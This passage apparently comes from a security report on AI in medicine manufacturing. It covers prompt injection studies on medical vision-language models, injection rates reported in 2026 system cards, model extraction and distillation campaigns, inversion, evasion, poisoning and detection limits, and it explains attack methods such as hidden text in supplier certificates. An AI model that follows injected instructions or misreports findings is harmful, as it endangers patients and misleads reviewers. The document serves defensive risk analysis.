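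### The medical experiments

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested whether injected text could make a model overlook cancer. They asked four models to describe images, including scans, endoscopy pictures, skin photographs and tissue slides, from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. In 594 attacks, they added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy, either in the prompt or as text in an image. Every image showed a cancer, so any answer that reported none was wrong.

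| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

None of these models was reliable enough for diagnosis even without an attack, but the increases are still large. Some of the injected text was so small or pale that a person could easily overlook it. On GPT-4o and Reka Core, such text did about as much harm as large, clear letters. Pale text was less effective on the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of cancers with large, clear letters and 14% with pale text, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 58% and 33%, respectively.

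Clusmann and colleagues also tried to defend against the attacks by adding an instruction to behave ethically to the prompt. This cut the attack success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not help the other three models. Adding a second model that checked for malicious content and could replace the first model's answer did not help those three either.

Some of the same researchers later tested attacks on video. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) used 100 clips of operations to test models on tasks such as detecting bleeding. With false text on screen throughout the clip, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80% to 50% and that of Qwen 2.5-VL from 70% to 16%. The researchers also had the models assess the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before giving a verdict. The attacks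 corrupted these assessments too, so a surgeon who checked the model's reasoning might have found false observations that supported the false conclusion.

If the vial company replaced its inspection model with a vision-language model, anything printed on a vial's label could become an injection.

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested three small, cheap models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, in simulated conversations with patients covering 12 medical situations. The researchers added an injection to the message in which the patient asked for treatment, and checked whether the model's next recommendation was unsafe. The recommendation was unsafe in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%) with the injection and in 4 of 108 without it. In October 2025, the researchers tried a refined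 attack on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, five times each. The attack was meant to make the models recommend thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. It worked in 14 of the 15 conversations.

The attacker in this study had an advantage that a supplier would not have. The injection was part of the patient's own message, as if a malicious browser extension had rewritten it, and a model is supposed to do what its user asks. The 94.4% figure therefore does not apply to instructions in documents.

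Some of the injections were also fabricated studies and guidelines. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly could still treat a fabricated guideline as genuine, because a guideline is data. The false specification in the document assistant's retrieval store, described in the previous section, poses the same problem.

### Attack rates in 2026

Developers have since released several generations of models, and the best ones resist injection much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 participants tried to manipulate AI agents through outside content without the user noticing. They made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5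 Pro.

The security company Gray Swan has built a benchmark from attacks in its competitions. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, reports that attackers on this benchmark had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with 15. For the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, the rate was 9.2% with 15 attempts, and for most of the others it was between 24% and 53%.

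These rates depend on the attacker as well as the model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, its rate on Gray Swan's benchmark was 2.0% after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder. In the September system card, which included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, the same model's rate was 4.8%. The difference was far greater in a set of coding tasks, where Gray Swan used an automated attacker that improves with training. One version of the attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5, while a version trained for longer on more varied attacks succeeded in 90.93%.

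Anthropic also measured how much its additional safeguards helped Fable 5.1. The main safeguard is a detector that checks incoming content for injected instructions before the model acts on it. In the browser test, a classifier also blocked potentially dangerous actions.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts without additional safeguards | Successful attempts with them |
|---|---|---|
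| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer's graphical interface | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Using a web browser | 2.64% | 0% |

The coding figures are close to a worst case, because the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios Anthropic used for the test and had 200 attempts at each. The document assistant's suppliers can't practise attacks on the tool itself, but one who guesses which hosted model the company uses can practise on that model through an account with the same host. Attacks that work on one model sometimes work on others. Anthropic's browser test used attacks that testers had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and some still succeeded against newer ones. However, Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed models.

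Most of the failures recorded for Fable 5.1 came from an older model. Anthropic's system passes a request to that model when a classifier detects certain cybersecurity or biology content. In the harder coding test this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was on the older model. Fable 5.1 resisted the attack in all 2,826 requests it answered itself. A medicine manufacturer's documents about bacteria and toxins might conceivably trigger the biology classifier, and the manufacturer would then get summaries from a model it had not chosen or tested.

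A vendor's figures for direct injection may be a poor guide to the document assistant's risk. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate in OpenAI's tests for attacks typed into the chat, but a higher one for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content.

Gray Swan's benchmark counts harmful actions, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making unintended payments, but not omissions from a summary. A model may well have learned to ignore a request in an email to forward private messages, because such requests look suspicious. It is less clear that the model would ignore a plausible note in a certificate about which results to include. The company would have to test this on its own kinds of document. Even if every attack failed, the test would give only an upper limit on the success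 rate, and only for attackers like those in the test.

### Filters and training

A company that builds on a hosted model can't retrain it to resist injection, but it can choose a model that resists well and add its own filters. The simplest filter blocks known phrases. David C warns against relying on this because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, and the EchoLeak email got past even a trained detector by sounding like normal business. The company can also mark outside text, for example with tags that tell the model to treat the contents only as data. This makes attacks harder, but the model reads the tags and the text as one sequence, so the tags don't create a real boundary.

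Removing hidden text is more promising, since the company can do it with ordinary software. The document assistant could turn each page into an image and read the text from that, so white letters on a white page would disappear. Pale or tiny letters might survive, and Clusmann and colleagues showed that models can act on text that people overlook. A supplier could also put the instruction in visible small print, which few people read.

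### Can it be fixed?

David C argues that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Developers can repair this flaw in ordinary software, but David C thinks that with a language model they can only make attacks less likely and limit the damage, and that a company that can't accept the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for the job. OpenAI also acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

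The Decoder was more hopeful, suggesting in its headline that Opus 5 might have solved prompt injection for browser agents, since no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In Anthropic's September browser test, Opus 5 again had no failures with all safeguards on, but 2.09% of attempts succeeded without them. This is good progress against the attacks that testers had at the time, but Opus 5's coding results are a reason to be careful about calling the problem solved.

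Another group of researchers assumes that the model will sometimes be fooled and restricts what the surrounding software lets it do. David C names a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, from Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications on preventing injection through design. In one such design, a planning model sees only the trusted request and writes out the steps, for example:

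1. Fetch the certificate for this batch.
2. Extract the test results.
3. Send them to the reviewer who asked.

A separate reading model with no access to tools then processes the certificate. It can only return values, such as a test result, which ordinary code uses to carry out the steps. Like a parameterised query, this fixes the command before the data arrives. An attacker can't change the steps or who receives the results by rewording the certificate, because the model that reads it doesn't control either.

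The guarantee depends on the ordinary code being correct and the request being trustworthy. It also weakens if a value from the document determines where something is sent. For example, if the plan is to reply to the address on the certificate, the supplier chooses the address, so the code has to check it against an approved list or ask a person.

These designs make the tool less useful because the plan can't change in response to what the documents contain. If the certificate refers to a separate annex for the endotoxin result, an unrestricted assistant could open the annex, but a restricted one could do so only if the plan allowed it. The company could have staff approve each exception, but this would give them more work, and they might start approving without looking. Keeping outside documents away from the model altogether also makes the tool less useful. Reddy and Gujral note that Microsoft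 reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages, and that Copilot may then miss relevant information.

The two claims can both be true, because the NCSC's is about the model, which may always be open to manipulation, and the designers' is about the actions of the whole system. David C also recommends this kind of design. In one simple version, which David C takes from an online discussion, a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A supplier can't edit the company's quality records, so the document assistant shouldn't be able to edit them after reading a supplier's certificate.

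This design mainly prevents harms that the document assistant can't cause yet, since the assistant has no email access and can't write to records. The assistant's main risk is a false summary, which the design doesn't prevent because the summary is one of the values that the reading model returns.

The company could restrict those values further by having the reading model fill ten slots, one for each test, and having ordinary code compare each number with the company's own limits. If the model left out the endotoxin result, the code would raise an alarm about the empty slot. An attacker would have to get the model to enter a false number, such as 2.1 instead of 4.1, which is still possible. But the slots would exclude free text, such as a remark that the supplier has changed its source of raw material, and reading such text is the main reason to use a language model. If all the certificates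 have the same layout, the company could extract the numbers with ordinary software, without a model.

### What the reviewer can catch

Clusmann and colleagues recommend that human experts double-check critical decisions. A radiologist can check the model's answer against the scan, but a reviewer who sees only the document assistant's summary has no independent evidence to check it against. Unless they notice a contradiction or remember that there should be ten results and not nine, a manipulated summary looks just like a normal one, and their approval adds hardly any protection. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about medical advice, where injected recommendations are hard to distinguish from a model's normal answers.

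A reviewer who opens the original certificate can see an endotoxin level of 4.1 next to a limit of 2.5, even without finding the white text. Reading every original would catch the omission but use up most of the time the tool saves. The company may have to do this anyway for batch approval, and draft EU rules would exclude language models from critical manufacturing uses.

For less critical documents, the reviewer could read a random tenth of the originals. If a supplier doctors one certificate, that certificate has a 90% chance of escaping the check. If the supplier doctors 20, the chance that all of them escape is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Random checks are therefore fairly good at exposing a supplier who does this repeatedly, although the company may have used some of the material by then. The company should choose which originals to check without the tool's help, because an instruction that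 can make the tool leave a failed result out of a summary might also make it mark the document as not worth checking.

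## What can an attacker do by sending queries to a trained model?

Besides injecting prompts into a model's input, an attacker can learn from its outputs. With enough outputs, they can build a copy of the model and try millions of inputs on it without the original's owner seeing any of them. When they find an input that the copy gets wrong, they can use it on the original. The copy can also make it easier to recover information about the people in the original's training data.

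### Copying a simple model exactly

Suppose a company sells hospitals online access to a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from 20 measurements. The model is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds and a common one in medicine. It multiplies each measurement x by a weight w, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

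Here w·x is short for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀. An attacker who receives p can undo the curve by calculating the log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The attacker knows x and can calculate the left-hand side, which leaves 21 unknowns, the 20 weights and b. Each answer gives one linear equation, so 21 independent queries are enough to solve for the whole model, provided that the service returns exact probabilities. ("Independent" means that no query only repeats what the others already determine.)

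If the model uses two measurements, an attacker can recover its parameters with three queries. Suppose the service returns 0.20 when both measurements are 0, 0.50 when only the first is 1, and 0.10 when only the second is 1. The log-odds are −1.39, 0 and −2.20, so the intercept b is −1.39, the first weight is 1.39 and the second is −0.81. The attacker can then calculate that the model will return 0.31 when both measurements are 1, without sending a fourth query.

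Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied logistic regressions trained on a range of datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At Google's prices at the time, an attack would have cost less than ten cents. The amount of training data didn't affect the cost, so a model built on years of hospital data costs no more to copy than any other with the same number of features. The researchers also copied models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's commercial services. One on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds.

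*Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017) argues that a real attacker has little reason to aim for a perfect copy, partly because owners retune their models often, sometimes daily. That reason applies less to a validated model, because change control may keep it the same for months or years, and a copy stays accurate for as long as the original doesn't change.

### Copying a deep model approximately

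The algebra fails for neural networks because their equations are nonlinear and have no neat solution. The attacker has to train a copy instead, adjusting its parameters until its answers match the ones they collected. The copy may match those answers well but differ from the original on other queries.

An attacker can copy a small neural network almost exactly by sending it queries. Tramèr and colleagues copied a network with 2,225 parameters. With 1,112 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 98.2% of test inputs, and with 11,125 queries, or five per parameter, it agreed on 99.96%. If the same rate held for an image classifier with 25 million parameters, the attacker would need 125 million queries, so they would probably settle for a copy that does the same job about as well. Such a copy is often good enough for finding inputs that fool the original.

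In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) explain that earlier methods of near-exact copying do not work on commercial language models, partly because these models are far larger and partly because their users send words, which an attacker cannot change by tiny amounts to see how the output changes. They did, however, recover one layer exactly, apart from some mathematical ambiguity that does not affect the outputs.

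Their attack exploits the last step of a language model, which turns a list of h internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In one version of Meta's LLaMA, h is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so every list of 32,000 scores is a mixture of the same 4,096 patterns. An attacker who collects more than 4,096 lists will find that each new one is a combination of earlier ones. The number of lists at which this starts reveals h, and the patterns reveal the last layer. The services returned only the top few scores, but they let users raise the scores of chosen tokens, so the researchers could work out the rest.

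Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, they found only the hidden dimension, h, and estimated that recovering the last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had approved the experiment, and OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. One layer is not enough to run the model, but few people had expected an outsider to recover any parameters of a commercial model.

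### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers do it legitimately to make cheaper versions of their own models. In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all said that Chinese companies were distilling their models without permission, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges to three companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The numbers in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which describes campaigns by seven laboratories, are much larger:

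| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

The companies mostly wanted the model's reasoning, the working it produces before its final answer, because this is valuable training material. Hosts usually hide it or show only a summary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes a similar attempt on its own models. The operators extracted the reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the model, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database.

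These are accusations by companies against their competitors. A joint advisory by three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), supports them. It names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy.

Hosts have had some success in stopping this. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. But a 90% cut would still leave Alibaba with 15 million of its 151 million exchanges, nearly as many as the three companies in the February disclosure had collected together. Copiers can also get more from the data they do collect. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences looked effective only because researchers had tested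 the copy straight after distillation. Those defences failed when the copier then trained the copy by reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers). Approximate reasoning, reconstructed from data that current services readily provide, improved the copies as much as the full hidden reasoning did.

These campaigns don't target the company that runs the document assistant, but they could affect it in two ways. First, its requests may go somewhere unexpected. Anthropic found that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as its own model's. Some of those requests contained confidential company data. Resellers of access to US models also often save their users' exchanges and sell them for training. A medicine manufacturer that bought cheap access from a reseller could expose its deviation reports this way, and might be using a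 different model from the one it tested.

The company could also be mistaken for a distiller. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that hosts subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful. Anthropic looks for signs such as a large number of requests with the same structure, all aimed at one narrow task. The document assistant's requests could look like this, because it sends the same instructions with every case, all year. A host would presumably also consider other evidence, such as who pays for the account, and there are no reports of a regulated company receiving altered answers by mistake. Still, the company should ask its host whether it alters answers and whether it would tell a customer, because a reviewer could not detect the changes.

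### Recovering information about patients

Model inversion is the reconstruction of training data from a model's outputs. Fredrikson and colleagues demonstrated it on a face-recognition model that returns a probability for each person it was trained to recognize. The attacker starts with a meaningless image and repeatedly changes it to raise the probability for one person. The image gradually comes to resemble that person's face.

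An attacker who can see only the model's answers needs about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one face, or around 800,000 to reconstruct every face from a model that recognizes 40 people. Tramèr and colleagues first copied the model with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy. This took about one-twentieth as many queries, and the faces looked the same as those reconstructed from the original model.

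Faces are an unusually easy case because each class in the model is one person. In a chest X-ray classifier, a class such as "pneumonia" covers thousands of patients, so inverting it is likely to give a blurred average. Tramèr and colleagues saw a similar result with a model trained on handwritten digits, where the attack recovered what looked like the average "3" or "7".

The best-known medical experiment used a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, based on a patient's age, weight, genes and other details. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), Fredrikson and colleagues assumed that an attacker had the model and knew a patient's background and current dose. The attacker could then guess the patient's genetic markers up to 22% more accurately than by using only the markers' overall frequencies. The guesses were only about 5% less accurate than those of a model built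 specifically to predict the markers.

Whether this counts as a leak is debatable. The model describes how genes and doses are generally related, so the attacker can make much the same guess about a patient whose data the developers never used. A published table of doses by genotype would help the attacker too. The patient might not care whether it is called a leak, but the question matters for the defence, because removing someone's record from the training data would hardly protect them.

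Membership inference depends much more on the individual record. Models are often more confident about examples from their training data than about new ones, especially if they have partly memorised them. An attacker who already has someone's record can submit it and use the model's confidence to judge whether the record was in the training data.

A successful test can still give weak evidence about a particular person. For example, a model might be very confident about 80% of the records in its training data and 40% of similar records outside it. If half of the attacker's candidates were in the training data, a very confident answer gives a 67% chance that the candidate was one of them. If only one in 100 was, the chance is 2%. An attacker with a short list of likely participants therefore learns more from each confident answer than someone who tests the whole population of a city.

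### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. In its simplest form, a training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S).

The developer would have been almost as likely to end up with the same model without one patient's data. Developers usually achieve this by capping the influence of each example on each training step and adding random noise. The version they use for neural networks also allows a small probability that the bound fails.

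The guarantee holds whatever the attacker does, even if they have the model file. Their odds that a given record was in the training data can rise by at most a factor of e^ε. An attacker who starts at 50% can therefore reach at most 52.5% when ε is 0.1, 73% when ε is 1, and 99.97% when ε is 8. The last limit is close to worthless as a guarantee, although actual attacks may do far less well than it allows. If the unit of protection is a single scan and a patient has ten scans, the patient's ε is ten times larger.

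Differential privacy reduces accuracy, since noise that hides one patient also obscures patterns that depend on few patients. Fredrikson and colleagues trained differentially private versions of the warfarin model and simulated clinical trials with them. When ε was small enough to stop the inversion attack, the simulated patients had a higher risk of stroke, bleeding and death. This was an early study of one drug, and private training has since improved, but the result is a good reason to test a private model's clinical performance as well as its privacy. The inspection model does not need differential privacy because it has no patient data to protect.

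### Finding an input that fools the model

In the last step of the chain, evasion, the attacker alters an input so that the model gets it wrong. A linear model is the simplest illustration of why small alterations can be enough. It gives an image x the score s = w·x + b, and a positive score means "reject".

Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01. The attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, which is two or three steps on the usual scale of 256 shades of grey. They darken the pixels with positive weights and brighten those with negative ones, so that every change lowers the score:

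10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

If the score is the log-odds of a defect, this is enough to lower a cracked vial's predicted probability of being defective from 62% to 38%, so the model accepts it. A vial with a predicted probability of 99% would need a change of about 0.046 per pixel, which is easier to see.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each pixel gets lighter or darker by 0.01 at random, most of the changes cancel out. When all the weights have the same absolute value, the typical shift in the score is

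√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01,

a hundred times less than the attacker's. A company might test its model on a million noisy images without seeing a shift of even 0.1. Ordinary robustness tests with noise, blur or changed lighting are worth doing because these things happen on a production line. They show how the model copes with bad luck, though, and say very little about the worst image that someone could construct.

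For small changes to an image, a deep network behaves roughly like a linear model, although it does not have one fixed weight per pixel. An attacker who has the model or a copy can use standard training software to calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel's value.

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson and colleagues tested altered images on three classifiers that detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin images. The classifiers' accuracy on normal images was between 87% and 95%. On all three, it fell to zero when the attacker had the model, and below 40% when the researchers prepared the images on a separately trained model. An attacker who can get suitable images and train their own model may therefore not need to query the original. The researchers suggested insurance fraud as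 a motive, since a provider could alter a scan to justify a treatment.

The experiment assumed that the attacker could change the image file after the camera had made it. Mitra and colleagues looked at whether someone could get that far with real devices. For a breast-cancer detector, they list the hospital's image archive as a possible way in, because the archive has a known vulnerability and the detector reads its images from there. The attacker would not have to touch the detector. (The FDA's draft guidance of 2025 names evasion and inversion among the threats to such devices.)

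Their most detailed scenario concerns d-Nav, an app that calculates insulin doses. The attacker breaks into a patient's home network through an unpatched Wi-Fi router, intercepts the glucose meter's readings and replaces them with falsely high ones. The model then recommends too much insulin, and the patient's blood sugar falls dangerously low. A language model generated these steps from a description of the system and a published flaw in the router; Mitra and colleagues did not carry out the attack. The steps don't account for any safety margins the device might have. The scenario also depends little on machine learning, since a falsely high reading would mislead a simple dosing formula too. But it shows that the security of a device's model can depend on equipment that the manufacturer neither made nor chose.

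### How well the defences work

Query limits do not protect a logistic regression that an attacker can copy with 21 queries. They are more useful for deep models, but only if the attacker cannot get more accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February averaged fewer than 700 per account, so a limit of 1,000 per account would not have affected the average account. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed in unrelated requests from ordinary customers. Defenders therefore have to look for patterns across accounts. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, combines this with model training, safeguards on individual requests and enforcement against offenders. A hospital or factory can defend itself more easily than a public service because it can assign each account to a named employee.

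Rounding the outputs slows an attacker down. If the sepsis service rounds to two decimal places, an output of 0.99 could stand for anything from 0.985 to 0.995, which puts the log-odds between 4.2 and 5.3. But near 0.50 the log-odds are accurate to within 0.02, so the attacker can choose inputs that produce outputs in that range and send a few more of them. Even hiding the probability does not prevent copying. Tramèr and colleagues used class labels alone to build copies that agreed with the originals on over 99% of inputs, although some kinds of model took up to 100 times as many queries.

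A watermark lets an owner prove that someone has copied the model. The owner trains the model to give odd answers to a few secret inputs, then checks whether a suspect model gives the same answers. This may help in court, but it comes too late to prevent evasion. A watermark is also awkward in a validated system because it is a backdoor, and the owner would have to document why it is harmless.

Input checks can be very effective against tampering with data on its way to the model. If the camera signs each image cryptographically, the computer beside the vial line can reject any image that was changed afterwards. A signature does not help if the attacker changes the vial itself or controls the camera. Simple plausibility checks, such as comparing a glucose reading with the previous hour's, would force the attacker to make smaller changes. Detectors that look for statistical traces of evasion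 are less reliable, because an attacker who knows about the detector can search for an input that fools both it and the model, and Carlini and Wagner defeated ten such detectors in 2017.

Adversarial training deals with the model's weakness more directly. At each step, the developer finds the small change to each training image that does the most damage, and trains the model on the changed image:

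choose θ to minimise the average of max L(θ, x + d, y), where no pixel in d exceeds a set limit.

L is the model's error on image x with the correct label y, and d is the change. Madry and colleagues tested this on small photographs of ten kinds of object in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018):

| Training | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under a strong attack |
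|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The model became much harder to fool, but it still failed on more than half of the attacked images and made over twice as many mistakes on normal ones. Later researchers have improved both figures, largely with bigger models and more data. The trade-off might be milder for vials under fixed lighting, which vary less than photographs of animals and vehicles. But the company's acceptance test allows only five missed defects in 1,000, so the model can lose very little accuracy. If evasion is a remote risk on the company's line, adversarial training could cause the model to miss more cracked vials than it helps catch. The training also protects mainly against the kind of change the developer chose, and a strip of tape on the glass is a different kind.

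### Confidence scores and explanations

Much of the information that helps an attacker also helps the people who use the system. An inspector who rechecks rejected vials can work faster with a confidence score and a heat map that marks the suspected crack. These can also show reviewers when a model has low confidence or is relying on the wrong part of the image. Draft EU rules would have manufacturers log both confidence scores and the features behind a decision.

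A heat map shows an attacker roughly which pixels to change. With a linear model, an explanation can reveal all of the model's parameters. If the sepsis service lists how much each measurement contributed to the log-odds, each contribution is the weight times the measurement. The attacker can divide each contribution by its measurement to get all 20 weights from a single query, and can then calculate b from the probability.

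The company can show scores and explanations to inspectors and other staff inside the plant, and leave them out of anything that outsiders can query. It also needs to protect the logs, because an attacker could use a year of images and their exact scores to train a copy of the model.

### How likely are these attacks?

Copying through queries is clearly a threat to models that anyone can pay to use. The sponsors of the 2026 campaigns were rich and stood to gain commercially, but hardly any model on a factory floor would attract such attackers. The risk to a diagnostic service on the public internet is somewhere in between, because competitors might want a copy and its training data may contain patients' records.

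The inspection model is on a closed network and accepts only images from its own camera. An operator could try to copy it by slipping one test vial a minute onto the line for an eight-hour shift and noting whether the arm pushes it off, which would give 480 labels a day. Tramèr and colleagues needed 11,125 queries with confidence scores to copy a much smaller network, and could have needed 100 times as many with labels only. At 480 a day, that many queries would take the operator more than six years.

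An intruder who has reached the computer beside the line can copy the model file directly, and has little need for evasion either, because they can raise the reject threshold, block the signal to the arm or edit the result in the batch record. Attackers of medical devices can also exploit conventional security flaws without having to fool a model. Mitra and colleagues mention a recall in the FDA's most serious class, affecting over 90,000 insulin-pump users, because of a possible security flaw in the pumps' remote controllers.

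Evasion becomes more attractive to an attacker if the company protects everything else well. The audit trail records a changed threshold, and a replaced model file no longer matches the approved hash. An altered image leaves the approved software and settings unchanged, so the only trace is a cracked vial recorded as having passed inspection.

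## What does an attack do to the validated state?

Change control assumes that a tested system will keep behaving as it did in testing until someone changes it. An attacker can alter that behavior while leaving every approved setting as it was, for example by hiding an instruction to the document assistant in white text in a supplier's certificate. A poisoned model can also reach the production line through a change that was approved and signed.

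### Which evidence stops being true

| Attack | Evidence that no longer holds | Records that could reveal it | Change control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The acceptance test, or the conclusion that the model is fit for its intended use | Origin and labels of the training images, re-inspection of accepted vials | The company approves the poisoned model as a normal release |
| Replacing the model file | The claim that the model in use is the one tested | Hash checks, access logs | Bypassed |
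| False document in the retrieval store | The claim that the tool relies on approved documents | The store's audit trail | Bypassed, if the store is under change control at all |
| Prompt injection | The assumption that incoming documents contain only data | The original document, the full text sent to the model | Nothing to record |
| Evasion | The description of the inputs | Stored images, camera signatures, re-inspection | Nothing to record |
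| Model extraction, inversion and membership inference | The confidentiality requirements and parts of the risk assessment | Query logs for each account | Nothing to record |

Poisoning does the most damage to the validation file. Whether or not the contractor's mislabelled images got into the test set, the system was never really in a validated state, and each periodic review has wrongly confirmed that it was. A backdoor leaves the model's accuracy, precision and recall almost unchanged. The consultancy USDM's *AI, Adversarial Attacks, and Insider Threats in Life Sciences* suggests that testers would probably detect malicious activity through its effect on these metrics, which is true of crude poisoning but not of backdoors.

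A prompt injection does not invalidate the earlier test results, and a periodic review that compares the current configuration with the approved one will show no difference. To reconstruct what happened, the company needs the original file and the exact text its software sent to the host, including any hidden lines the reviewer did not see.

The effect of an evasion attack on the validated state depends largely on how the company described the model's inputs. An amber vial is clearly outside an approval for clear glass, but a photograph of a clear vial with slightly altered pixels might still fit the description. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a 2025 draft on AI in medicine manufacture, would have companies describe all common and rare variations in the inputs and identify possible erroneous inputs. This would make it easier to record an altered image as outside the approved use, although the model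 would still score it. The draft would also have companies assess any change to the physical objects that a model uses as input. That covers a new type of vial, but an operator who paints dots on cracked vials to get them past inspection would not report the change for assessment.

Extraction does not change the validated function. The inspection model still rejects the same vials after someone has copied it, so the company has no reason to repeat the acceptance test. However, the company should revisit the risk assessment if it rated evasion as low risk because attackers did not have the model. The maker of a diagnostic device would also have to find out whether the attacker had recovered patient information.

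### Why drift monitoring can miss an attack

Companies monitor models for drift, a change over time in the inputs or in the model's performance. On a production line, nobody knows the true condition of every accepted vial, so the number of rejects is the easiest thing to watch.

Suppose the line inspects 1,000,000 vials, of which 1,000 are defective. An attack cuts the model's sensitivity from 99% to 90%, while its specificity (the share of good vials it accepts) stays at 99.9%.

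| Per million vials | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defective vials rejected | 990 | 900 |
| Good vials rejected | 999 | 999 |
| Total rejects | 1,989 | 1,899 |
| Defective vials accepted | 10 | 100 |

Ten times as many defective vials reach patients, but total rejects fall by only 90 per million vials. If rejects vary only by chance, their standard deviation is about √1,989, or 45, so the fall is about two standard deviations. That might prompt someone to check, but only after a million vials. In one batch of 100,000, expected rejects fall from 199 to 190, with a standard deviation of 14, so nobody could tell the affected batch from an ordinary one.

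Real production varies more than this. If the number of defective vials rose from 1,000 to 1,100 per million, the weakened model would reject 990 of them and the total would be back at 1,989. A fall in rejects also looks like an improvement in production. *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025), an industry guide to inspecting injectable medicines, gives typical action limits of 0.5% to 1% for critical defects in products without a production history. These limits detect when a process makes too many defective vials, but not when a model fails to reject them.

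Monitoring the inputs does not help much either, because a hundred altered images in a million barely change the average brightness or any other summary statistic of the set.

The company can detect an attack more easily from its reject data if it counts each type of defect separately. Its inspectors already recheck every reject, so they know which ones were defective. Suppose all 90 additional misses are of one type, which accounts for 200 of the 1,000 defects. Confirmed rejects of that type fall from 198 to 108 per million, a drop of more than six standard deviations. Even in a single batch, the fall from about 20 to 11 is two standard deviations. An attacker could avoid such a large drop by spreading the misses across all types or by letting fewer defective vials through.

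### Tests that would catch it

A more direct method is to run vials with known defects through the machine. EU rules for sterile medicines, as quoted in the trade magazine PDA Letter, require companies to test automated inspection with representative defects before start-up and at regular intervals throughout the batch. In a test with 100 defective vials, the healthy model would miss about one and the weakened model about ten. If the company allows up to three misses, the weakened model has less than a 1% chance of passing, and the healthy one has about a 2% chance of failing.

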